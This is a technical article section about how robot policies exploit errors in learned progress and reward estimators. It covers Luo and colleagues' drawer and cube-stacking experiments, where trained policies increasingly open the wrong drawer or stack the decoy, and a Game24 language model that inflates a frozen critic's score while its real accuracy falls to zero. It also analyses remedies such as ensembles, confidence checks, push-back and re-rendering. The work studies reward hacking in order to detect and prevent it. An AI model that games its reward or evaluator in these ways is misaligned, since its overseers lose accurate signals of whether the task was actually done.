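*PACE* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence that accurate stage boundaries help. Its estimator predicts the remaining cost of an attempt, using boundaries from the simulator or, on real robots, from people. Within ten steps of a boundary, its average error was 77.0, compared with 136.0 for a version without stage information. Success on ten long simulated tasks rose from 73.8% to 83.3%. Within a stage, the labels still mostly follow elapsed time.

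Better timing doesn't help when the robot follows the right procedure on the wrong object. A robot that opens the upper drawer by mistake still reaches, grips and pulls in the correct order, so a stage-based score can rise smoothly to the end. Chen and colleagues left demonstrations with serious mistakes or missing stages out of SARM's training data, so little in that data would teach the estimator to distinguish the wrong object from the right one. Event annotators could mark a wrong-object rollout as making no further progress if they had examples of such failures. Zhai and colleagues included wrong-object interactions in VLAC-Cut's training data, yet the survey *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* reports that VLAC-Cut often scored wrong-object failures as high as a typical success.

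## The case for limiting what a policy can gain from the estimate

Some researchers expect every estimator to make errors like VLAC-Cut's. Better data and labels can make these errors smaller or rarer, but some will remain, and reinforcement learning will tend to find them. On this view, the training method should limit how much reward a policy can collect from a wrong estimate.

### How choosing the highest score selects for error

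Suppose a robot can handle a drawer in 1,000 different ways, all of which leave it exactly half open, so true progress is always 0.5. The estimator's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest-scoring behaviour will still score about 0.82 on average. The extra 0.32 is all error, because choosing the highest score selects the behaviour with the largest positive error.

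The expected overestimate grows with the number of behaviours to choose from:

| Equally good behaviours | Expected overestimate of the best-scoring one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.32 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.49 |

When behaviours differ in quality, choosing by score also finds better ones. If true progress also has a standard deviation of 0.1, the best-scoring of 1,000 behaviours scores about 0.46 above average, and half of that difference is true progress. A policy can therefore improve at the task while collecting undeserved reward, as happened in the drawer experiment.

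Errors also tend to be larger in *out-of-distribution* states, those unlike the estimator's training data. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 equally good behaviours resemble the training data and have errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, while the other 100 do not and have errors with a standard deviation of 0.20. The best score exceeds the true value by about 0.16 in the first group and about 0.50 in the second, so the highest-scoring behaviour overall is almost certain to come from the second group. A policy can therefore move towards states where the estimator is least reliable, even if novelty itself is not rewarded.

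In practice, similar movements tend to get similar scores, so 1,000 rollouts offer far fewer than 1,000 independent chances of a large error. But some errors don't average out to zero. If an estimator overrates every rollout in which the robot opens the wrong drawer, the policy can gain from that error without relying on chance.

### Penalising disagreement between estimators

An *ensemble* is a set of models trained for the same job, for example from different random starting weights. Averaging their scores shrinks the errors that each model makes independently, but leaves the errors that they share. With N models, the standard deviation of the averaged error is

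$$\sigma_{\text{average}}=\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{shared}}^2+\frac{\sigma_{\text{own}}^2}{N}}$$

For the best-scoring of 1,000 equally good behaviours, the expected overestimate becomes:

| Errors | One model | Average of 5 | Average of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Half of the variance shared | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| All shared | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

Estimators trained on the same demonstrations with the same labels are likely to share errors. If no training video shows the upper drawer being opened under an instruction to open the middle one, adding more estimators doesn't supply the missing example.

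A stricter method also penalizes disagreement among the models. The reward is their average score minus λ times the standard deviation of their scores, so a larger λ gives a larger penalty. Suppose five models score an unfamiliar arm position at 0.9, 0.3, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.8. The average is 0.60 and the standard deviation is 0.29, so with λ = 1 the reward falls to 0.31. If the same models score a wrong-drawer rollout at 0.82, 0.80, 0.78, 0.81 and 0.79, the penalty is only 0.01 and the reward is still 0.79. The penalty therefore does little to reduce the reward for errors that the models share. It also lowers the reward for a new and correct way of doing the task if the models disagree about it.

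Wan and colleagues describe such penalties for policies trained on rollouts from a learned model of the environment. MOPO penalises uncertain predictions from an ensemble of these models, and MOReL treats a state-action pair as unknown when the ensemble's predictions are inconsistent. Without these penalties, a policy could exploit prediction errors, much as it could exploit errors in a progress score. But recorded data contain the true next state for every prediction, so the models learn from correct targets. Progress estimators usually have no comparable record of true progress, and a label error in their training data affects every member of the ensemble.

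### Withholding reward when the match is uncertain

Another approach is to give no reward unless the robot's behaviour clearly resembles part of a successful attempt. In *RARM*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to compare five-frame video clips, using videos of people, animals and vehicles but no robot data. The model learned to give a pair of clips a high score if both came from the same part of a video, and a low score if they came from different parts or different videos, or if one clip ran backwards.

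To turn these comparisons into a reward, RARM needs one successful demonstration of the task:

1. Cut the demonstration into overlapping clips, and give each a progress value according to its position in the video.
2. Compare the robot's most recent frames with every clip and find the best match.
3. Accept the match only if its score is within 0.5 of the best score that this clip gets when compared with the demonstration's own clips.
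4. If the accepted clip's progress is higher than any reached so far in the episode, record the new value and give a reward of 1. Otherwise, keep the old value and give 0.

Yang and colleagues chose this rule because failures in their training runs often left the estimator without any confident match but did not reliably lower its progress estimate.

RARM's recorded progress never falls within an episode, so a policy gets no reward for losing progress and regaining it. If the reward counted every rise in an ordinary progress score, the policy could collect more reward by repeating this cycle. If the demonstration has 20 clips, the rule can give a reward at most 20 times per episode.

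The rule creates other incentives, though. Every advance earns 1, whatever its size, which favours small advances over large ones. A robot that matches all 20 clips in turn earns 20, while a faster one that matches only every second clip earns 10. In simulation, Yang and colleagues also gave a reward of 5 for success and subtracted 0.5 per step, which discourages delay. RARM also subtracts nothing when progress is lost, so a robot that opens a drawer and lets it slide shut keeps the reward it earned. Both incentives follow from the formula, and neither has been observed as an exploit.

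On a real two-armed robot, Yang and colleagues trained the π0 policy with DSRL, the method that selects among movements the policy can already produce. After 90 training rollouts per task, the successes in 30 test rollouts were:

| Task | Before training | Completion reward | Robometer | RARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer | 10 | 23 | 20 | 29 |
| Pick eraser from box | 5 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Hand over object | 2 | 14 | 5 | 23 |
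| Fold clothes | 2 | 7 | 9 | 25 |

On the handover task, Robometer did worse than the completion reward after 30, 60 and 90 training rollouts, so adding a dense score can hinder learning. RARM has a large advantage on the two harder tasks, but it differs from Robometer in much more than the confidence check, and it had a demonstration of each task to compare against.

Yang and colleagues tested the check more directly on one simulated task from LIBERO and one from Meta-World, with five seeds each. Policies did worse when the researchers removed the check or made it very strict. They also compared one successful and one failed attempt at folding clothes. The failed attempt received half as much reward as the successful one with the check, and 1.89 times as much without it. One pair of rollouts is too few to establish how often the check works.

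In another test, the researchers pushed the simulated arm off course during an attempt. Success with RARM fell from 95.6% to 78.9% after a 10 cm push and to 48.2% after a 20 cm push. With Robometer, it fell from 48.8% to 34.7% and 23.7%. RARM kept a larger share of its original success rate after the smaller push, but both lost about half after the larger one.

A confident match can still be wrong. In one simulated pulling task, policies trained about as well when the object in the demonstration differed in colour, shape and texture from the one in front of the robot. Yang and colleagues present this as evidence of robustness, and it does make demonstrations easier to reuse. It also suggests that a match depends little on which object the robot is handling. If so, a robot that pulled the upper drawer might produce a confident match with a demonstration of pulling the middle one. The results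 are success rates, so they don't show how often a wrong object passed the check.

The check may also withhold reward when a robot finds a good route that doesn't match anything in the demonstration. Yang and colleagues say that covering different ways of solving a task remains an open problem, and that repetitive tasks are hard because similar-looking moments can belong to different stages.

### Lowering scores on the policy's own rollouts

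An estimator that stays fixed gives a policy unlimited time to find its errors. *PROGRESSOR* (2025) and ProgAgent instead keep updating the estimator during training and push its scores down on the policy's own behaviour, a step known as *push-back*. In ProgAgent, Tan and colleagues have the estimator output a normal distribution over progress, so that it gives both an estimate and a degree of uncertainty. Training combines two losses:

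$$L=L_{\text{expert}}+\beta L_{\text{push}}$$

The first loss trains the estimator to predict the time-based progress of frames in expert videos. The second pulls its predictions for frames from the policy's rollouts towards an average of 0 with a large spread. The constant β sets how strong this pull is. If the policy discovers an odd arm position that scores 0.8, that position starts appearing in its rollouts, and the second loss lowers its score.

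The published loss covers all the policy's rollouts, with no exception for successful ones. An image of a fully open drawer then appears in the expert videos with a target of 1 and in successful rollouts with a target of 0. If the predicted spread stays fixed, the two losses balance at

$$\text{predicted progress}=\frac{\text{expert label}}{1+k}$$

where k is the strength of the downward pull relative to the upward pull for images like this one. It rises with β and with how often such images appear in the policy's rollouts compared with the expert videos.

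Suppose the policy is good at the task and spends most of each episode with the drawer already open. For the open drawer, k might be 1.5, which lowers its score from 1 to 0.40. A partly open drawer with an expert label of 0.6 appears less often, so its k might be 0.25 and its score 0.48. The estimator would now rate the unfinished state higher, and a reward for changes in the score would penalise finishing. Whether this happens depends on β, on how long episodes continue after success, and on how much the policy's rollouts differ from the demonstrations. This outcome follows from the loss, but nobody has reported it for ProgAgent. The loss also creates a milder problem, because it only lowers the scores of successes that look unlike any demonstration.

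Excluding successful rollouts from the second loss would solve this, but it requires knowing which rollouts succeeded. A completion signal could identify them. Using the estimator itself to identify them would exempt its false positives from the correction.

Tan and colleagues tested ProgAgent on a sequence of three simulated tasks. It reached 98.8% success at pressing a button, 73.5% at opening a door and 72.6% at closing a window. Rank2Reward, which learns a reward from the order of video frames, reached 43.1%, 54.8% and 61.7%. ProgAgent also includes methods for retaining earlier skills and for running many simulations at once, so its higher success rates can't be attributed to the reward alone. Removing the push-back made results on the window task substantially worse. This supports the approach on one task, but doesn't show whether the push-back removed exploits or helped in some other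 way.

### Accepting more missed successes

An estimator can withhold reward from behaviour that deserves it (a false negative) or reward behaviour that doesn't (a false positive). False negatives leave the policy with less to learn from, while false positives teach it the wrong behaviour. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* that false positives do more harm, and that a reward should avoid them even if that means more false negatives.

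In the theoretical part of their argument, they treat the learned reward as an estimate of how much reward the agent can still earn from each state. If this estimate never exceeds the true value, an existing theorem limits how far the learned policy can fall short of the best one. False negatives keep the estimate low, so the theorem still applies, but a single overestimate can violate its condition.

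Their experiments used video games and grid worlds, not robots. The agents earned the environment's own reward, plus an extra reward for behaviour that a vision-language model rated as similar to a written instruction. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the aim was to fetch a key and leave the room, agents earned the extra reward even for falling off cliffs.

Huang and colleagues compared false negatives and false positives using an artificial reward with access to the game's internal state. One version randomly removed a percentage of the correct rewards for reaching subgoals (false negatives). Another added rewards a tenth as large, each available only once, to the same percentage of irrelevant states (false positives). The false positives reduced the final score more, but a game has far more irrelevant states than subgoals. With 10 subgoals and 10,000 irrelevant states, an error rate of 10%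 removes one reward of 1 and adds 1,000 rewards of 0.1. The test shows that small false rewards can do serious damage when there are many of them, which is realistic, but not that one false positive does more harm than one false negative.

Their remedy, BiMI, has two parts. The first gives a reward of 1 only when the similarity passes a high threshold, and only once per instruction. The second reduces the reward for instructions that the model detects too often. If "climb the ladder" accounts for 40% of detections in the previous training round, completing it earns 1 − 0.4 = 0.6.

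With one of the two reward models that Huang and colleagues tested, the average scores were:

| Reward | *Montezuma's Revenge* | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game's own reward | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Plus similarity to instructions | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Plus one-time reward above a threshold | 0.137 | 31.2 | 10.7 |
| Plus full BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |

The unfiltered reward made agents perform worse in all three games. With BiMI, agents did better than with no learned reward in Minigrid, and possibly slightly better in *Montezuma's Revenge*. In Crafter, every version of the learned reward did worse than no learned reward. Crafter requires agents to repeat actions such as drinking water, and Huang and colleagues explain that BiMI's second part penalises this repetition.

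A bonus for exploring new states did better than BiMI in all three games. Combining the two gave the best results in *Montezuma's Revenge* (0.267) and Minigrid (57.7), which suggests a cautious reward works best when something else encourages exploration.

BiMI's threshold also guards only indirectly against false positives. Huang and colleagues choose it so that about 90% of example successes pass, which limits how many successes the reward misses but not how many failures pass. A threshold can only separate behaviours that the model scores differently. In the drawer experiment, Robometer's success detector fired more often on wrong-object failures than on successes, so a stricter threshold might remove more successes than failures.

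### What happened when the critic stayed fixed

An experiment outside robotics shows how large this kind of error can grow. Han, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models*, trained a language model on Game24, a puzzle in which the player must combine four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. They used a *critic*, a learned model that estimates whether a partly generated answer will turn out to be correct. A program could check every finished answer exactly.

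In one run, Han and colleagues trained the language model to raise the critic's value while keeping the critic fixed. Between updates 250 and 1,500, that value rose from about 3 to over 80, while true success on the same puzzles fell from 78% to 0%. The values are log-odds, so the predicted probability of success rose from about 95% to near certainty. In an otherwise identical run, they kept retraining part of the critic on newly checked answers. The language model's accuracy on unseen puzzles ended at 57.5%, compared with 0.5% with the fixed critic and 44.0% before training.

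They report that better frozen critics failed in the same way within a few hundred updates. However, the training method put unusually strong pressure on the critic because it used the critic's gradient, which shows how to change an answer to raise the value the critic assigns it. Robot policies usually learn from an estimator's scores, not its gradients, so they may find its errors more slowly. The successful run also depended on checking new answers exactly throughout training, which a robot without a completion signal cannot do.

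### Choosing among a few candidates

The critic that failed as a fixed training target was good at picking answers. When Han and colleagues used it to choose among several attempts at the same puzzle, it picked a correct one 94% of the time, compared with 55% for a random choice. Progress estimators can therefore be used more cautiously, to filter demonstrations or rank finished rollouts while another method generates the behaviour.

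Wan and colleagues explain that errors tend to average out when the candidates come from a process with no access to the score. The risk also grows with the number of candidates. Suppose one rollout in 1,000 contains a behaviour that always gets the top score without doing the task. A program that picks the best of four rollouts has a 0.4% chance of encountering this behaviour, and one that picks the best of 1,000 has a 63% chance. Under full optimisation, once the policy finds the behaviour, each update makes it more common.

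Repeated selection can have the same effect as optimisation. Suppose the overrated behaviour makes up 1% of rollouts, and a program keeps the best-scoring rollout from each group of four. The behaviour then makes up 3.9% of the selected rollouts. If a new policy imitates these perfectly and the process repeats, the share rises to 15%, 47% and 92% over the next three rounds. Four rounds of choosing the best of four amount to choosing the best of 256. A filter used once on human demonstrations is therefore much safer than the same filter used in a loop on a policy's own rollouts. Using the estimator to rank policies that were trained on it carries a similar risk, since their rollouts already reflect its errors.

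Low optimization pressure doesn't help much against an error that is already common. The untrained drawer policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. If Robometer's detector accepted 73.4% of the successes and 89.4% of the wrong-object failures, as it did on the recorded rollouts, and rejected every other failure, the filtered data would be half successes and half wrong-object failures. That would be a useful improvement on the original 17% success rate, but a policy imitating the data would still learn to open the wrong drawer half the time.

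### Adding the estimate to a completion signal

Where a completion signal exists, the estimate can serve as a smaller bonus on top of it. Suppose a robot receives 1 for completing the task, plus 0.5 times the estimated progress (between 0 and 1) at the end of the attempt. A failed attempt then scores at most 0.5 and a successful one at least 1, so no error in the estimate can rank a failure above a success. The limit has to apply to the whole rollout, because a bonus added at every step would let a robot accumulate more than the completion reward by waiting.

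The bonus can still discourage risky attempts. Suppose the robot can stop at an overrated state that scores 0.9, or try for a success that works with probability q and otherwise leaves it with nothing. With w = 0.5, trying earns more on average only if q is above 30%. With w = 0.1, the threshold falls to about 8%. Potential-based shaping can remove this incentive to stop entirely under its stated conditions.

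A small weight w may offer less protection than it appears to. Some algorithms compare each rollout with others in its group by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation. This cancels out the weight whenever a group contains no success. If a group consists of two failed rollouts that the estimator scores at 0.9 and 0.1, they receive values of +1 and −1 whether w is 0.5 or 0.001. The policy most needs the estimate in groups without a success, because the completion signal gives it nothing to learn from, but an overrated failure in such a group also gets the full benefit of the estimator's error.

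## Do accuracy and rising success show that a reward is safe to optimise?

A team can cap, filter or correct a reward model's errors only if it knows about them. Teams usually look for errors by testing whether the model scores successes above failures on recorded rollouts, and by watching whether the success rate rises during training. Lee and colleagues treat accuracy on held-out videos as a guide to how well a policy will learn, and most real-robot results for general-purpose reward models are success rates. In the drawer experiment, Luo and colleagues found a reward that passes both checks but still trains the robot to open the wrong drawer.

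### Training against a frozen reward

The robot runs a *diffusion policy*, which starts from random noise and refines it in several steps into a short sequence of movements. Luo and colleagues used PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, to train all 252 million parameters of the network that does the refining. They kept Robometer frozen and gave it the instruction and eight frames from a camera that the policy doesn't use. The success probability it predicted at the last frame was the only reward.

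The control runs used the same starting policy, algorithm and number of rollouts, but took their reward from the simulator. This reward was the distance the middle drawer was open at the end, divided by 54 mm and capped at 1, so a drawer left half open earned partial credit. After training, each policy attempted the task on the same 512 random seeds. The joint positions recorded by the simulator determined whether each attempt counted as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.

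The changes from the starting policy, in percentage points with 95% intervals, were:

| Reward | Runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer, success probability | 5 | +10.2 (6.8 to 13.6) | +10.9 (7.3 to 14.5) |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 (1.2 to 10.6) | +11.6 (8.0 to 15.4) |
| Robometer's published recipe | 3 | +5.7 (2.5 to 8.9) | +11.1 (7.7 to 14.5) |
| Completion signal | 5 | +13.9 (9.5 to 18.3) | +1.6 (−2.0 to 5.2) |

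Wrong-object failures rose by 9.2 to 13.5 points in the five Robometer runs and by at most 4.1 points in the five control runs. Only two of the 252 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five separate them this cleanly, which gives a p-value of 0.008. Three more runs with each reward, on a second machine, showed the same separation. Over all eight runs per reward, Robometer produced 8.3 points more wrong-object failures than the completion signal (5.0 to 11.6).

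Even the rise in success was less useful than it looks, because a rollout counts as a success if the middle drawer opens, whatever happens to the upper one. Over the eight Robometer runs, successes rose by 10.0 points, but about half of the increase came from rollouts in which the robot also pulled the upper drawer open. Successes in which it left the upper drawer alone rose by only 4.8 points, compared with 10.8 under the completion signal.

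Only the recipe runs used Robometer's progress output. Luo and colleagues summed the recipe's per-step rewards and gave the total at the end of each rollout, which they let run to its full length. Their runs therefore test which outcomes the recipe rewards, but not the effect of its step-by-step feedback or early resets.

A second starting policy, on a different drawer layout, showed a smaller effect. Over five runs, Robometer raised wrong-object failures by 3.8 points, 5.3 points (2.5 to 8.1) more than the change in three control runs. This policy had already trained against both reward models, so it is a less clean starting point. Luo and colleagues' comparison of each seed before and after training shows that training mostly turned attempts that achieved little into attempts that opened a drawer, whether or not it was the right one. Across the five runs, 302 attempts changed from other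 failures to successes, and 189 changed from other failures to wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, and 50 changed the other way.

### On a physical robot

Luo and colleagues then ran the policies on a Franka arm in front of a cabinet that matched the simulated one. The policies had trained only in simulation. The starting policy made 120 attempts, and three policies trained on each reward made 40 attempts each:

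| Policy | Successes in 120 | Wrong-object failures in 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 13 | 10 |
| Trained on Robometer | 21 | 29 |
| Trained on the completion signal | 24 | 12 |

The rate of wrong-object failures was 14.2 points higher with Robometer than with the completion signal (4.2 to 25.0). Each of the three Robometer policies made at least nine such errors in 40 attempts, while no completion policy made more than five. These results show that the learned habit persists on a real robot. No policy learned from real attempts, so we don't know whether reinforcement learning on a real robot would produce the habit.

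### Why an accuracy of 0.85 hid the fault

Luo and colleagues measured Robometer's accuracy by *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 if every success scores higher than every failure.

On the starting policy's 512 rollouts, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850. These rollouts contained 88 successes, 72 wrong-object failures and 352 other failures. The overall figure is an average of two comparisons, weighted by how common each type of failure is:

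$$A=\lambda A_W+(1-\lambda)A_N,\qquad \lambda=\frac{72}{72+352}\approx 0.17$$

Here $A_W$ is the score for telling successes from wrong-object failures, and $A_N$ is the score for telling successes from the other failures. Robometer's $A_W$ was 0.539, barely better than guessing, and its $A_N$ was 0.914. The weighted average is 0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.850.

Wrong-object failures have so little weight that they can hardly affect the overall AUROC, which would still have been 0.76 if every one of them had scored higher than every success. Robometer came closer to that extreme on the second drawer layout. Over 20,992 rollouts from before, during and after training, its AUROC was 0.813 overall but 0.372 between successes and wrong-object failures. In 13 of its 16 highest-scoring rollouts, the robot opened the wrong drawer.

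The weights also shift as the policy learns. After training on Robometer, wrong-object failures made up about a third of all failures, up from a sixth. If the two comparisons had kept their original values, the overall AUROC would have fallen to about 0.78. A test on the starting policy's rollouts can therefore overstate how accurate the reward will be on rollouts from the policy trained with it.

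To find out why Robometer scored the wrong drawer so highly, Luo and colleagues took 3,584 rollouts and changed only the instruction. The average scores were:

| Instruction | Rollouts that opened the middle drawer | Wrong-object failures (upper drawer) |
|---|---|---|
| Open the middle drawer | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Open the top drawer | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Open the bottom drawer | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Pick up the cup | 0.01 | 0.02 |

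Robometer's scores distinguish opening a drawer from picking up a cup, but they hardly depend on which drawer the instruction names. This is consistent with its training, in which each mismatched example paired a video with an instruction from a different task. Two tasks drawn from a million trajectories will rarely differ only in which of two similar drawers the robot should open. Luo and colleagues recommend adding examples in which the robot performs the same action on another object in the scene.

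They also tried subtracting the score under "open the top drawer" from the score under the real instruction, hoping to cancel the credit for opening any drawer. This lowered the AUROC between successes and wrong-object failures to 0.19, because naming the top drawer raised the scores of the correct rollouts most.

### Which outcomes grow

An outcome can spread without outscoring success. Luo and colleagues explain this with a standard idealisation of reinforcement learning, in which the policy maximises its average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy $\pi_0$:

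$$\sum_\tau \pi(\tau)\,r(\tau)-\beta\sum_\tau \pi(\tau)\log\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)}$$

Here τ is a rollout, r(τ) is its reward, and π(τ) is the probability that the trained policy produces it. A smaller β means a weaker penalty and so a stronger push for reward. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one rollout to another can't raise the total, so r(τ) − β log(π(τ)/π₀(τ)) must be the same for every rollout. Rearranging gives

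$$\pi(\tau)\propto\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

Adding up all the rollouts with outcome c gives the share of that outcome after training:

$$p(c)\propto p_0(c)\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{r/\beta}\mid c\right]$$

The starting shares were 17.2% successes, 14.1% wrong-object failures and 68.7% other failures. Their average Robometer scores were 0.64, 0.61 and about 0.18. Suppose every rollout gets exactly the average score for its outcome, and β = 1. The three shares are then proportional to:

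- successes: 0.172 × e^0.64 = 0.326
- wrong-object failures: 0.141 × e^0.61 = 0.259
- other failures: 0.687 × e^0.18 = 0.822

Dividing each by their sum, 1.408, gives about 23%, 18% and 58%. Successes and wrong-object failures both grow at the expense of the low-scoring failures. Stronger optimisation continues the pattern for a while:

| β | Successes | Wrong-object failures | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|
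| Before training | 17% | 14% | 69% |
| 1 | 23% | 18% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 23% | 47% |
| 0.1 | 61% | 37% | 2% |
| 0.01 | 96% | 4% | 0% |

For large β, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the average for all rollouts, which was 0.32 here. Wrong-object failures averaged 0.61, so they became more common even though successes scored slightly higher. They start to become less common only when the overall average passes 0.61, by which time they make up about 37% of attempts.

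The last row of the table is optimistic because it depends on every success outscoring every wrong-object failure, and real scores overlap. Under strong optimisation, the highest scores matter most, so the outcome with more of them comes to dominate. Luo and colleagues saw this in a more restricted version of the drawer task, where training could only choose among 24 fixed noise sequences for an otherwise frozen policy. In two runs with the GRPO algorithm, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 and from 14 to 53 out of 64 attempts, while successes fell from 12 to 4 and from 10 to 4. The falling success rate would have exposed the exploit here, but it is harder to notice when optimisation is weaker.

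Full training doesn't match the idealisation exactly, because a policy can learn movements it never made before. To test the formula, Luo and colleagues applied it to the individual scores of the starting rollouts and chose β so that the average reward rose as much as it had in training. For Robometer, the formula predicted 9.7 points more success and 7.2 points more wrong-object failures, and the measured changes over eight runs were 10.0 and 10.2. It was less accurate elsewhere. For a reward that multiplied Robometer's score by that of a separate success classifier, it predicted 27.7 points more success, but the measured gain was 15.5. The formula seems better at predicting which outcomes will become more common than by how much.

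Stopping training early doesn't remove the problem either. In the runs from the second starting policy, success had risen by 1.1 points and wrong-object failures by 0.7 points after ten rounds, and both kept rising until round 40. Ending the runs at round ten would have given up most of the benefit along with the harm.

### Predictions on a stacking task

Luo and colleagues made predictions for a second task before training on it, because an explanation found after the fact may fit only the case that inspired it. The robot had to place a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. In half of the starting policy's 48 demonstrations, a person had stacked the decoy. The policy had learned to choose a cube mainly by its position, so it stacked the decoy about as often as the target.

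This changes which rollouts compete. On the drawer task, a wrong-object failure could take the place of almost any other attempt. Here, the policy's main choice is which position to take a cube from, so stacking the decoy takes the place of stacking the target. The prediction therefore depends on which of the two scores higher. With a decoy of a slightly different red, the average Robometer scores were:

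| Cube on the block | Taken from the first position | Taken from the second position |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Near-red decoy | 0.52 | 0.67 |

Robometer scores the correct cube slightly higher than a decoy from the same position. But a cube's position affects its score more than whether it is the correct cube, so a decoy from the second position (0.67) outscores a target from the first (0.55). Luo and colleagues predicted that wrong-object stacks would become more common when the decoy was in the second position, but not when it was in the first.

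Both predictions held in three training runs each. With the decoy in the second position, training with Robometer raised wrong-object stacks from 20% to 69% of attempts. Wrong-object stacks disappeared in the control runs, which rewarded only a correct stack. The difference between the two rewards was 68.8 points (61.0 to 76.9). When the cubes swapped places, training with Robometer reduced wrong-object stacks from 18% to zero.

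The third prediction is the most informative. Luo and colleagues returned the near-red decoy to the second position but replaced it with a blue one in half of the training attempts. A blue decoy from that position scored only 0.17. If the policy could choose separately for each colour, it should still learn to stack the near-red decoy. But if it made one choice of position for both colours, the low scores for blue should push it towards the first position and the correct cube. Luo and colleagues predicted that it would move to the correct cube, and wrong-object stacks again fell from 18% to zero. Whether the near-red decoy in the second position caused wrong-object stacks therefore depended on what else the policy encountered during training. Task success reached 88% in one of the two arrangements without wrong-object stacks and 84% in the other.

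These results support the explanation more strongly than the drawer results do alone. They also show that applying it takes judgment, because a mistake about which behaviours the policy can trade against each other can reverse the prediction.

### A check before training

Luo and colleagues turned the rule into a check with four steps:

1. Run the starting policy once on a fixed set of seeds.
2. Label each rollout as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
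3. Score every rollout with the reward that will train the policy.
4. Flag the reward if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the rollouts they compete with.

The check needs between 120 and 512 rollouts, while one training run uses 5,040. Luo and colleagues applied it in nine studies, two of which used the repaired reward described below:

| Task and reward | Wrong-object score | Score of competing rollouts | Flagged? | Extra wrong-object failures compared with the true reward, in points |
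|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | Yes* | 9.2 |
| Drawer, RoboReward-8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | Yes | 9.7 |
| Drawer, Robometer's recipe | 0.70 | 0.63 | Yes | 9.2 |
| Drawer, Robometer, second starting policy | 0.70 | 0.34 | Yes* | 5.3 |
| Drawer, repaired Robometer | 0.19 | 0.27 | No | 0.0 |
| Stacking, near-red decoy second | 0.67 | 0.55 | Yes | 68.8 |
| Stacking, near-red decoy first | 0.52 | 0.73 | No | 0.0 |
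| Stacking, near-red or blue decoy second | Lower overall | 0.67 | No | 0.0 |
| Stacking, repaired Robometer | 0.01 | 0.55 | No | 0.0 |

The asterisks mark two predictions made after training. The other seven were made before training, and coin tosses would have a 1 in 128 chance of getting them all right. But these seven cover only two tasks and share starting policies and reward models, so they amount to fewer than seven independent tests.

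The size of the score gap doesn't predict how bad the exploit will be. The gap was 0.29 for Robometer, 0.16 for RoboReward and 0.07 for the recipe, yet wrong-object failures rose by more than 9 points with all three. One likely reason is that training rescales the learning signal in each round, so a small difference in reward can have as much influence as a large one.

A more serious limitation is that someone has to identify the type of failure in advance. If the labels had been only "success" and "failure", the 424 failures on the drawer task would have averaged about 0.25, below the overall average of 0.32, and Robometer would have passed the check. The wrong-object failures stand out only when they have their own label. A simulator can apply that label automatically, and a person can apply it to videos of a physical robot, but neither method checks for a type of failure that nobody has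 thought of.

For the check to detect a failure, the failure also has to occur before training. A behaviour that appears in one rollout in a thousand has about a 60% chance of being absent from 512 rollouts, in which case the check can't detect it, even if training on the reward would make it common.

Luo and colleagues also applied the check to videos of the starting policy on the Franka arm. Wrong-object failures averaged 0.59 (ten rollouts), successes 0.34 (13 rollouts) and all attempts 0.10, so the check would have flagged Robometer on real images too.

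### Putting the other objects back

If the exploit depends on credit for moving the wrong object, removing the credit should stop it. Luo and colleagues did this by changing the images that Robometer receives. After each rollout, the program:

1. restores the simulator's saved state for each of the eight reward frames;
2. moves every object that the instruction doesn't name back to where it started;
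3. renders the images again and gives them to the same frozen Robometer.

When the robot has opened the upper drawer, the new images show the arm in the same pose but the upper drawer in its starting position. The average score for wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, while the average for successes barely changed, from 0.64 to 0.61.

Three drawer runs with this *re-rendered reward* raised success by 14.1 points (10.0 to 18.2) and wrong-object failures by 1.9 points (−1.8 to 5.6). Training with the completion signal produced about the same changes. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had encouraged use of the decoy, three runs with the re-rendered reward raised success from 19% to 82% and ended with no wrong-object stacks. On the Franka arm, drawer policies trained on the re-rendered reward opened the wrong drawer in 13 of 120 attempts, compared with 29 for policies trained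 on ordinary Robometer scores.

Re-rendering the images might itself have changed the scores, so Luo and colleagues also re-rendered them without moving anything back. In three stacking runs, the policies still made between 47 and 91 wrong-object stacks in 128 attempts. One drawer run made 133 wrong-object failures in 512 attempts, up from 72. This is good evidence that credit for moving the objects caused the exploit and that moving them back removed it.

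A simpler rule is to give no reward whenever an object not named in the task moves, but this failed on the drawer task. In 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes, the robot also moved another drawer by more than a millimetre. Training with this rule reduced successes from 88 to 25 out of 512 attempts. The re-rendered reward avoids this problem because it ignores the movement of other objects, but this also means it gives the robot no incentive to leave the other drawers alone while completing the task.

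The method needs no labels of success or failure, but it needs a simulator because a real camera can't photograph the scene as it would have looked if the upper drawer had stayed put. An image-editing model might produce such a picture, but it would add errors, and Luo and colleagues didn't test one.

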